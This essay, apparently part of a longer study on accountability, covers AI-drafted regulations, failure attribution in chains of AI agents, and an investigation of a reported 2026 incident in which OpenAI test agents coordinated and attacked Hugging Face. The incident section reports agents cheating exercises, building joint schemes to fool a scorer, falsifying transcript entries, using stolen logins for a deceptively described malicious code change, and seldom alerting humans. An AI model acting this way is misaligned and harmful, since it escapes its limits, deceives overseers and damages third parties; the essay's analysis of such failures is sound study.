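Officials have begun to use language models for work that courts have assumed people do. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to pick out federal regulations for repeal, and that the housing department had used it on more than a thousand sections of its rules. In January 2026 the news organization ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that a rule needed only to be "good enough", not perfect.

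Some officials have also used language models to describe what they did. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted that body-camera video showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report on his use of force. He had given it a one-sentence description and several images. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the credibility of such reports. Any details the model added cannot be evidence of what the agent saw or why he acted.

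The reasons given for a regulation have never had a single human author. Staff, lawyers and contractors write most of an agency's explanation, and the head of the agency adopts it by signing. Under the *Chenery* approach, it makes no difference who drafted the text. If the Secretary of Transportation signs an explanation that Gemini wrote, a court can check it against the record, and she cannot later replace it with another. Writing about earlier forms of machine learning, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that an agency can usually meet its legal duty to give reasons by explaining what it designed an algorithm to do and how it tested the results, without accounting for every internal step.

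That argument works best when officials have chosen a goal they can state and measure, such as predicting which restaurants will fail an inspection. It applies less easily to a preamble explaining why an agency prefers one safety rule to another, because the preamble is supposed to contain the choice of goal. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, told ProPublica that a tool's ability to produce a lot of words does not mean those words amount to a good government decision. Black's worry about "more words" is also more serious now. When staff spent months writing an explanation, they had a chance to discover that it didn't work, as the highway safety agency might have done with airbags. A model can produce a fluent defence of a decision in minutes, whether or not anyone has examined the alternatives.

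A signature does not show that anyone considered the evidence. An agency making a rule must usually consider public comments. If a model sorts and summarizes 50,000 of them, the position resembles that in *Peko-Wallsend*. The official may rely on the summary, but if it omits an important objection, she has not considered that objection. An agency can reduce this risk by having staff check a sample of the comments against the summary. If the official reads neither the comments nor the summary, her signature still makes her accountable. But Hughes deferred to a Secretary's findings on the assumption that the Secretary had considered the evidence, and here that assumption is false.

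A challenger may also want to see the instructions that staff gave the model. An instruction such as "write a justification for repealing this rule", dated before anyone had studied the rule's effects, would be much like the emails in the census case. Agencies will probably argue that instructions and drafts are deliberative and stay out of the record under *Oceana*. This argument is plausible for the instructions, because they reveal the thinking of the officials who wrote them, but less convincing for the model's selection of evidence. Frankfurter protected the Secretary from questions to preserve the independence of a responsible official, and a court that examines how a program chose among 50,000 comments does not threaten anyone's independence.

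## How a decision passes through a chain of AI agents

To find out whether a program left out an important fact, an investigator has to know what each part of the program received and passed on. An AI agent receives its inputs through a harness, the software that carries out the model's actions and returns the results to it (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government). *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, calls a model on its own "stateless" because it has no lasting memory. The model can use only what it learned in training and what the harness or another agent puts in its context.

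### From the family's file to the letter

The table shows how the family's file moves through the benefits office when AI agents do the office's work. Here the earnings agent starts another agent to search the payroll records, so six instances take part.

| Step | What the agent's transcript contains | What it passes on | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator splits the question | the whole file and the rule for stopping payments | one narrow question to each of three agents | what the answers are for; a letter in which the mother says the couple are separating |
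| The residence agent searches the housing register | an entry last confirmed in January; a request in March to forward the partner's post | "Partner registered at address" | the date and the forwarding request |
| The search agent looks for a wage | a wage under the partner's name, with no date of birth | "Wage found", with the amount | that only the name matched |
| The earnings agent compares the wage with the limit | the amount and the limit | "Earnings above limit" | the amount and its source |
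| The exemptions agent reads the mother's form | a scan of the front page | "No exemption found" | that it read only one page |
| The orchestrator applies the rule | the file, the rule and three short findings | an order to stop the payment, with the findings | the rest of the file |
| The letter agent writes to the mother | the order and the findings | a letter telling her that she is not exempt | any sign that the findings were uncertain |

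"No exemption found" is a true report of a search that covered one page. The orchestrator takes it to mean that no exemption applies to the family, which is false. Delegation adds to this loss of information. The search agent could have warned that it had matched the wage by name alone, but the warning would have reached the orchestrator only if two summaries had included it.

Limited context causes a different kind of loss. If a file is too long, the harness has to omit or summarize part of it. Even a page that fits may have little effect, because language models tend to lose track of a task over long contexts, as Reid and colleagues note. The orchestrator had the mother's letter in its context from the start but did not connect it with the residence agent's finding. An investigator therefore can't conclude that a page influenced an agent's finding just because it was among the agent's inputs.

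An investigator may still be able to see information that one agent didn't pass to the next. If the office keeps all six transcripts, she can compare what each agent had with what it passed on, and find the step where the forwarding request was lost. If it keeps only the messages between agents, she will see three findings that appear equally well supported.

### Authority without the evidence

The orchestrator has the authority to stop the payment but sees almost none of the reasoning behind the findings. The residence agent has the evidence but does not know the wider purpose of its task. If it is told only to check whether a partner is registered at the address, it has little reason to mention where his post goes.

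Human departments divide the work in the same way. The manager who signs the officers' sheet has not read their evidence, and in *Peko-Wallsend* a minister approved a land grant on a summary that left out the mining company's letters. But an officer who has worked in the benefits office for a month knows what the sheet is for, and might mention the forwarding request because a family could wrongly lose its money. The manager may once have been an officer and so know which findings are often weak. An officer who has doubts next week can also call her, whereas the AI instance that searched the register will have ended by then.

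The office could make up for much of this by changing its instructions. It could tell every agent what its finding will be used for, and require each to state the date of its source, how many pages the source has, and how many it read. A manager could ask the same of her officers, but she would have to keep reminding them. The orchestrator would still have to act on the answers. A report that an agent read one page of two helps only if the office has also instructed the orchestrator to ask for the missing page.

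### Defining the step that failed

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, at which step, caused a chain of agents to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a formal definition that later researchers have used or modified. Let τ be a run, meaning a sequence of actions with one agent acting at each step, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistaken action, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones change in response. Call the altered run τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

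Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest and attribute the failure to the agent that made it.

This is the "but for" test applied to steps, with a rule for breaking ties. Zhang and colleagues call the agent it identifies "failure-responsible", but the test shows only that the agent contributed to the failure, not what it knew or could have known.

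Suppose the partner does live in the home and earns more than the limit, but the mother is a carer, so the payment should continue. The orchestrator would have continued the payment if the exemptions agent had noticed that the form had a second page and asked for it, or if the orchestrator had asked how many pages the agent had read. Both omissions are decisive errors, and the definition picks the exemptions agent because it acted earlier.

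Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step differently, as the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If the orchestrator was instructed to check each finding, the decisive step is its failure to check; otherwise, it is the exemptions agent's step. The two definitions can therefore identify different agents as responsible for the same failure, and under this one the answer depends on how the office assigned its duties. Neither definition covers the scanner that copied only the front of the form, or whoever set it up, because they are not among the agents in the run.

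### When no single correction is enough

In another family, the partner lives in the home and earns more than the limit, and no exemption applies, so the payment should stop. The residence agent wrongly reports that no partner lives there, and the earnings agent wrongly reports that the partner earns less than the limit. The two agents work in parallel, so correcting one finding does not change the other.

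| Findings corrected | Partner in the home? | Earns more than the limit? | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | continues the payment, wrongly |
| residence only | yes | no | continues the payment, wrongly |
| earnings only | no | yes | continues the payment, wrongly |
| both | yes | yes | stops the payment, correctly |

Each false finding was enough to keep the payment going, so correcting either one alone would not have stopped it. If the orchestrator had no duty to check, this run contains no decisive error, and the rule of choosing the earliest one cannot be applied. Similarly, no member of the appeals panel that voted 5 to 0 was pivotal. Under the NESS test, however, both false findings count as causes of the payment.

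This result depends on how the definition is read. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would also correct the earnings agent's error, and the residence agent would become the culprit if it acted first. But that reading makes the first mistake in any run decisive, even a harmless spelling error, because everything after it becomes correct. The definition is more useful if later agents respond to the correction but keep their own independent mistakes. The order of steps is also a poor guide when agents work at the same time, because it may depend only on which search finished first.

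*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly covers cases like this, where no single correction would rescue the run. It treats the correction that would most reduce the failure as decisive. A language model estimates how much correcting each step would help once all the earlier steps have been corrected. Suppose the residence agent acted first and the orchestrator reapplies the rule after each correction. Correcting the residence finding alone doesn't reduce the failure, but then correcting the earnings finding removes it, so the method would blame the earnings agent. If the earnings agent had acted first, the method would blame the residence agent. The Shapley value, which Mu and Najib use for the two cars, averages over both orders and would give each agent half the blame.

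Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which three agents had to find the missing character in a short program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's symbols. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution from them. The agents answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not fully resolved the failure, and they name step 12 as decisive. Someone repairing the system would want to know about all three steps.

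### How well can programs find the error?

Zhang and colleagues compiled Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. The tasks were questions that required searching the web, reading files or calculating. In 126 of the logs, a program had assembled a team of agents for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and four specialized agents, and some run to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault.

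Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the error. It identified the agent that made the error most accurately when given the whole log at once, averaging 53.5% correct. It identified the step most accurately when given one step at a time until it reported a mistake, but was correct only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero. On the Magentic-One logs, however, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time when it saw the whole log.

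Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it was given. Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, which covers 220 failures from three systems and records each agent's instructions, inputs, outputs and tool results. An AI investigator that could search all of this identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so most of the difference in step accuracy comes from knowing what each agent was given. Letting the investigator re-run the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

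This is a reason for the benefits office to keep full transcripts. An investigator who sees "No exemption found" but not the one-page scan can't tell whether the exemptions agent overlooked the ticked box or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are ambiguous in this way.

Other researchers have tried to improve accuracy by pointing the model to the relevant steps. Wang and colleagues have a model list possible mistakes and draw a graph of which steps depended on which. The model draws an arrow from one step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The method then searches the graph near the most likely error. The model guesses these dependencies without re-running the system to test them.

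*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which filters the log of a failed run before passing it to a language model. DuoTrace learns what steps in successful runs look like, then keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps in the failed run, along with their neighbours. Combined with an existing attribution method, the filter raised step accuracy on Who&When from 41.9% to 50.0%.

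*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by asking them directly. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on Who&When.

| Method | Source | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
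| GPT-4o, whole log at once | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Dependency graph, average of six models | Wang and colleagues | not reported | 44.8 | not reported | 20.7 |
| DuoTrace filter with an existing method | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 72.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
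| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Newer models find the step much more often than GPT-4o did, but even the best in the table miss it in about two-fifths of short logs and three-fifths of long ones. Small differences between the newest models mean little. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, which would mean that Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 long logs and Opus 5 in 10.

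Longer logs make it harder to find the step where the decisive error occurred, but not necessarily the agent that made it. This may be partly because all the long logs come from one system with the same set of agents, in which the web-browsing agent made the decisive error more often than any other. Someone who always blamed that agent without reading the log would be right fairly often. Early errors are the hardest to locate. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the AI investigator found 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. If an orchestrator divides the task poorly, this may not cause visible trouble until many steps later, when another agent's search fails. Real incidents can also be much larger than these tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, involved about 700 agents.

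Zheng and colleagues also examined why small models do so badly. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the failing step. Qwen 7B, a small open model, scored at best 14.3% on the short logs when prompted directly, but a probe of the same model reached 47.6%. They conclude that small models contain information about the error that does not appear in their answers. They also found that the answers usually improved when they strengthened the link between the parts of a model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer, which supports this conclusion.

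The probes had an advantage in this comparison, however, because they learned from labelled logs in the same benchmark. Their results may reflect where these particular systems tend to fail, as well as what the model had inferred about a given log. Zheng and colleagues probed only models with up to seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models such as Opus 5.

### When the experts disagree

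All these scores are valid only if the experts' labels are right. But in Who&When, each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels, and the three experts settled these by discussion. Chen and colleagues measured their experts' agreement before any discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and found 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement about which steps caused a failure is inherent to the problem and that researchers should not remove it. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an expert faults an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers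 that a reasonable way to start.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from poor records, which Chen and colleagues show can leave the cause ambiguous. Fuller traces would reduce this part. Some probably also comes from the study's design, since an expert who marks every slip will disagree with one who marks only serious mistakes, even if they agree on which mistake was the worst. The 56.1% figure therefore overstates how often experts would name different culprits.

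Better labels would not remove the rest of the disagreement. The experts who disagree about writing code first may agree on what happened but differ on what the agent should have done. Thompson and Feinberg made the same point about people, that what we pick out as "the cause" depends on what we expect of someone in that position. In other logs, such as the Unlambda case, several errors combined to produce the failure, and asking for one culprit forces the experts to choose among real contributors. Both are forms of the problem of many hands, or at least of its causal part.

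In and colleagues go further and blame the single-culprit assumption for language models' low scores in earlier tests. They had each model read a log several times, ranked the steps by how often the model marked them, and compared this with a ranking by how many experts marked each step. On a common measure where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs, where random guessing scored 0.31. On long logs it scored only 0.44, and random guessing scored 0.13. Models do look better on this test, but long logs remain hard even when there is no single right answer, so the assumption explains only part of the earlier results.

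An investigator at the benefits office could use the method without accepting the whole argument. A step that every reader marks, such as accepting one page of a two-page form, is an obvious place to begin repairs. If only one reader in three marks a step, the readers may disagree about how the office ought to work, and a director should settle that before anyone blames an agent.

### Finding the error is not finding the reason

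Failure attribution applies only to runs that fail. If the payment was rightly stopped, there is no decisive error to find, but the mother can still ask why it was stopped. If it was wrongly stopped, learning that the exemptions agent made a mistake does not tell her what else the order was based on.

Her lawyer would look for the rationale in the orchestrator's transcript, which contains the rule and the three findings, including the false one. She also needs evidence that the orchestrator acted on those findings, and its written reasoning may not accurately show how it reached the decision.

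Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that the logs of agent systems typically record effects, such as a change to a payment, but not the rationale that authorized them. He compares four kinds of decision system by six kinds of evidence, including a decision's context, logic and thresholds. He rates programs that follow fixed rules as producing five of the six by default, and chains of agents as producing none. These ratings are his own judgements, not measurements. Extra logging could help in some cases; for example, he rates the context of an agent's decision as partly recoverable if someone adds the necessary logs.

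The benefits office could use this difference by having a few lines of ordinary code, instead of the orchestrator, take the last step. The code would stop the payment if all three findings are "yes" and record the rule it applied. Anyone could then see why those findings led to the order. Each agent would still have to give the reasons for its own finding.

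## Reconstructing why about 700 AI agents joined one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of security exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI had not intended the messaging or the attack, so an inquirer had no order or decision sheet to start from.

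Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tried to reconstruct what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and a copy of the board with over 70,000 messages and files. That was too much for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This took roughly $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free.

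### Tracing messages to their authors

Agents chose their own names on the board and could post under any name. At least one accidentally posted under another agent's name. On 13 July some agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, but only 429 messages from the period are signed. The investigators therefore searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each message.

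To find out how well this worked, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files. Their analysis agents found the exact action behind 93. For six more, they found only a likely author, in some cases because the transcript broke off before the agent posted the message, and for the last one they found no author. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Since many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the collection records only a little over 90% of it.

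Showing who acted on a message is harder. For each stretch of each transcript, a model listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and the investigators matched the two lists. The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did next. Hutchins gathered similar evidence when he followed a landing speed from the card to the lever. But the scores are a model's judgement, and the investigators could not re-run the main model without a given message to see what it would have done.

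The earlier visits show that an incomplete collection can mislead. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack, looked for their authors in this set, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then searched for every run that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent. They had taken it for a phase of some project. With only the first set, they could have written a plausible account that overlooked one of the most active coordinators.

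### A mistaken belief about the scorer

In each exercise, an agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the specified way, which they had not intended. Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. ("Believed" here means that they wrote this in their chains of thought and acted accordingly.)

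OpenAI was not using any such scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flags. Because they falsely believed the scorer existed, they set up large joint projects to deceive it, and the attack grew out of one of these. Many agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

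The investigators had their analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
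| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program in the exercise | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis classified about 60% of the agents as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting to find solutions or other runs' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and they thought the two reasons were often hard to separate because an agent might want old records for either purpose. They still concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, partly because many agents were already confident that their exercise was impossible and so would have had little use for a solution.

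In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models "attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations" and adds that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. The two accounts are compatible if "solving" an evaluation includes passing it by any means, but they suggest different fixes. Hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that wanted to know how they would be scored, whereas telling them how the scoring worked might have removed one reason for the attack.

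Almost every agent in this sample held the main consideration itself, unlike in the benefits office, where no officer held the full rationale. But many of the agents lacked a clear idea of how the attack would serve that consideration. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned only that old logs might contain something new and that it had enough budget left to help the others.

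Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By Thompson's standards, this would be a poor excuse from an official. One agent refused to take part, calling the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

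These reasons don't explain why the agents were disposed to act on them. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training happened while agents were already using an earlier unauthorized board. Both facts may have contributed to the attack, although an agent probably wouldn't have given either as its reason. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigation didn't cover the effects of training.

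### The founder and the coordinators

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted the board's first message late on 8 July. It had concluded that its exercise was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder did not fully recognize its part in this, and reasoned in its chain of thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Anyone who relied on the founder's account would have concluded that the board had no founder. The investigators could correct this account because they had the other agents' transcripts, which show those agents finding the board and learning to post on it.

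The founder was partly right, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier without the founder's knowledge. OpenAI traces the practice back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes. Who started the messaging therefore depends on how far back an inquiry goes. Almost everything the METR and Redwood team saw dates from 7 July or later.

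About ten hours after the board opened, the founder passed its notes to a new agent that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July. These figures are uncertain because they compare assignments counted in two ways.

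The investigators picked 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that came from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

PHASEONE[big] was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, though it would be an obvious suspect. Most of the assignments it sent were about making cheating look legitimate. It sent some related to the attack, then seemed to lose interest when they turned up nothing useful. Other agents divided up the work, but according to the table, only a quarter of the agents that joined in the busiest hour cited an assignment or a division of labour. Someone looking for whoever gave the order would therefore miss most of the explanation.

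The founder contributed to the attack less visibly. On 9 July it came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone could get access. The next day another agent took up the search and succeeded. The investigators think a third agent had given it this assignment, because its chain of thought mentions reporting back to that agent. They are not certain, because they added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the transcript.

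Few of the 700 agents can have been pivotal. Of 533 agents that were already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in, and the attack would probably have gone ahead if any one of them had stayed out. The agents whose discoveries the others copied are more likely to have been pivotal, although another agent might have made the same discovery an hour later. A re-run of the kind that failure attribution relies on would settle this, but it is not feasible because it would need 1,200 agents, a live company's systems and a model that the investigators could not use.

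### False records and sympathetic analysts

Agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so those entries do not show what the agents really did. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators cannot rule out subtler forgeries, which would be harder to notice, and their search missed some cases they knew about, including one by the founder. In their chains of thought, the agents said they wanted to fool the scorer and hardly ever mentioned fooling people, but false entries mislead human investigators too. A separate search found no sign that agents had planned to manipulate their chains of thought, so the evidence about their reasons may be less affected than the evidence about their actions.

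The analysis agents were another source of error. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

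This bias affects some findings more than others. Anyone with access to the data can check whether a certain transcript contains the action that posted a certain message, but it is much harder to check a judgement about why an agent did something or whether it meant to deceive. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans comes from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the attackers were instances of that model. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot exclude deliberate deception by their analysis agents either, though they noticed none. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without these agents in the time available.

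### What people at OpenAI did

The METR and Redwood team's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry into the attack and its plans to prevent another, so the team did not trace what people had contributed to the attack. OpenAI's report covers part of that history. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, the internal team decided not to halt the work or tell anyone higher up.

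On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July heavy use by the agents brought down the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI took that service offline, made repairs, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day.

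OpenAI's report says that the significance of the earlier board was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for responding to incidents. This resembles Thompson's common case, where different people have the knowledge and the power. Applying his tests would require knowing who approved the restart, what the responders had told that person about the board, and whether someone in that post should have asked. OpenAI's account of these events refers to teams and staff without naming anyone. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

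### The terms of access

Before the investigation began, METR said a full one would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder. The team obtained the interviews and, for one week, nearly complete transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The investigators say that the period formally began on 26 June, but that they saw only one transcript from before 7 July.

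OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from chains of thought, so many of the reasons readers see are paraphrases.

Some readers argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions and removed parts of the text, and it could decline to invite the investigators back. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not examine how the agents' cooperation began.

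Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. These considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment, and state that apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice when they reported gaps in the data.

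If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's description of what the agents wanted, and might not have learned about the mistaken belief. Their assurance about redactions is also useful, because they gave it under their own names and a later inquiry could disprove it. But it covers only the material they saw, so the objection about the earlier weeks and the human decisions that OpenAI kept out of scope remains unanswered.

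## Naming in advance the person who must answer

Faults in an organization often persist because no one who knows about them has the power to correct them. Thompson proposed in 2014 that organizations give a named person both the knowledge and the power before anything goes wrong. That person would have what he calls design responsibility, the duty to watch over how the organization is arranged and to correct it.

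An inquiry starts from a past failure and separates individual errors from structural defects. If an officer in the benefits office skipped a page in front of her, the error was hers, but if the scanner copied only the front of each form, the defect was structural, because any officer would have missed the carers' box. The office then names someone to oversee how files move through it. If pages go missing again, the family can blame the overseer for not watching the process, even if a dozen people contributed to the loss.

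A faulty arrangement is usually the work of many people over many years, so Thompson does not rely on finding whoever designed it. He thinks the organization needs new posts whose holders do nothing but oversee, because adding the duty to existing job descriptions is not enough. He admits that it is ironic to treat a problem of many hands by adding more of them.

Overseers should be independent and knowledgeable. Thompson matches independence to his older test of compulsion, and knowledge to his test of ignorance. The two requirements can conflict, because people learn how an organization really works from friends inside it. A former benefits officer would know which findings are often weak, but she might hesitate to criticize the colleagues who told her.

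### Three commissions and their overseers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a bipartisan commission of ten members. The commission chose not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have split it. Thompson objects that its report therefore contains sentences such as "information was not shared", which don't show readers which post to redesign. Richard Clarke, the White House adviser on terrorism, accused the National Security Adviser, Condoleezza Rice, of not taking the threat seriously. But Clarke also had less access to the President than under the previous administration. The remedy might be a better adviser if Rice neglected her duty, but if Clarke's warnings didn't reach the President because his post had been lowered in rank, the remedy is to raise it again.

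The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill consisted mainly of independent experts, and Thompson rates its work more highly. The main agency that regulated offshore drilling was also responsible for promoting it, and the government later split the agency into three parts. Thompson doubts this is enough, because the people who know most about drilling tend to see it as the industry does. He favours adding a citizens' council that includes local residents. This would be horizontal oversight, in which bodies with different tasks work at the same level and don't supervise one another.

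Under vertical oversight, a higher body watches a lower one. The higher body may just repeat the lower one's work, and someone must then watch the higher body, and so on without end. Thompson uses the financial crisis that began in 2007 to show how to limit this regress. Banks paid rating agencies to judge the securities they wanted to sell, so an agency that gave poor ratings risked losing clients. In 2010 the US Senate voted for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new security. The banks would still have paid, but they could no longer have chosen the agency. The board would not have rated securities itself, so it would not have duplicated the agencies' work.

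This shortens the regress without ending it, since the Securities and Exchange Commission would have overseen the board and Congress oversees the Commission. But each higher body would have had less to check, which makes the regress tolerable. The greater weakness is that Congress dropped the board from the final law and did not extend citizens' councils beyond Alaska, where one already existed. Thompson's cases therefore show why someone might want named overseers, but provide little evidence that such overseers prevent disasters.

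### Senior managers in British finance

Britain has tried part of the idea on a large scale. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, reported in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It called the second tactic the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

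Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators run it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The main steps are:

1. The firm asks a regulator to approve each senior manager before appointment.
2. A statement of responsibilities sets out what that manager answers for, and larger firms keep a map of how the managers' duties fit together.
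3. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can discipline the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must prove the failure. Parliament had first put the burden of proof on managers, but changed this in 2016.
4. The firm itself certifies each year that certain staff below this level are fit for their jobs.

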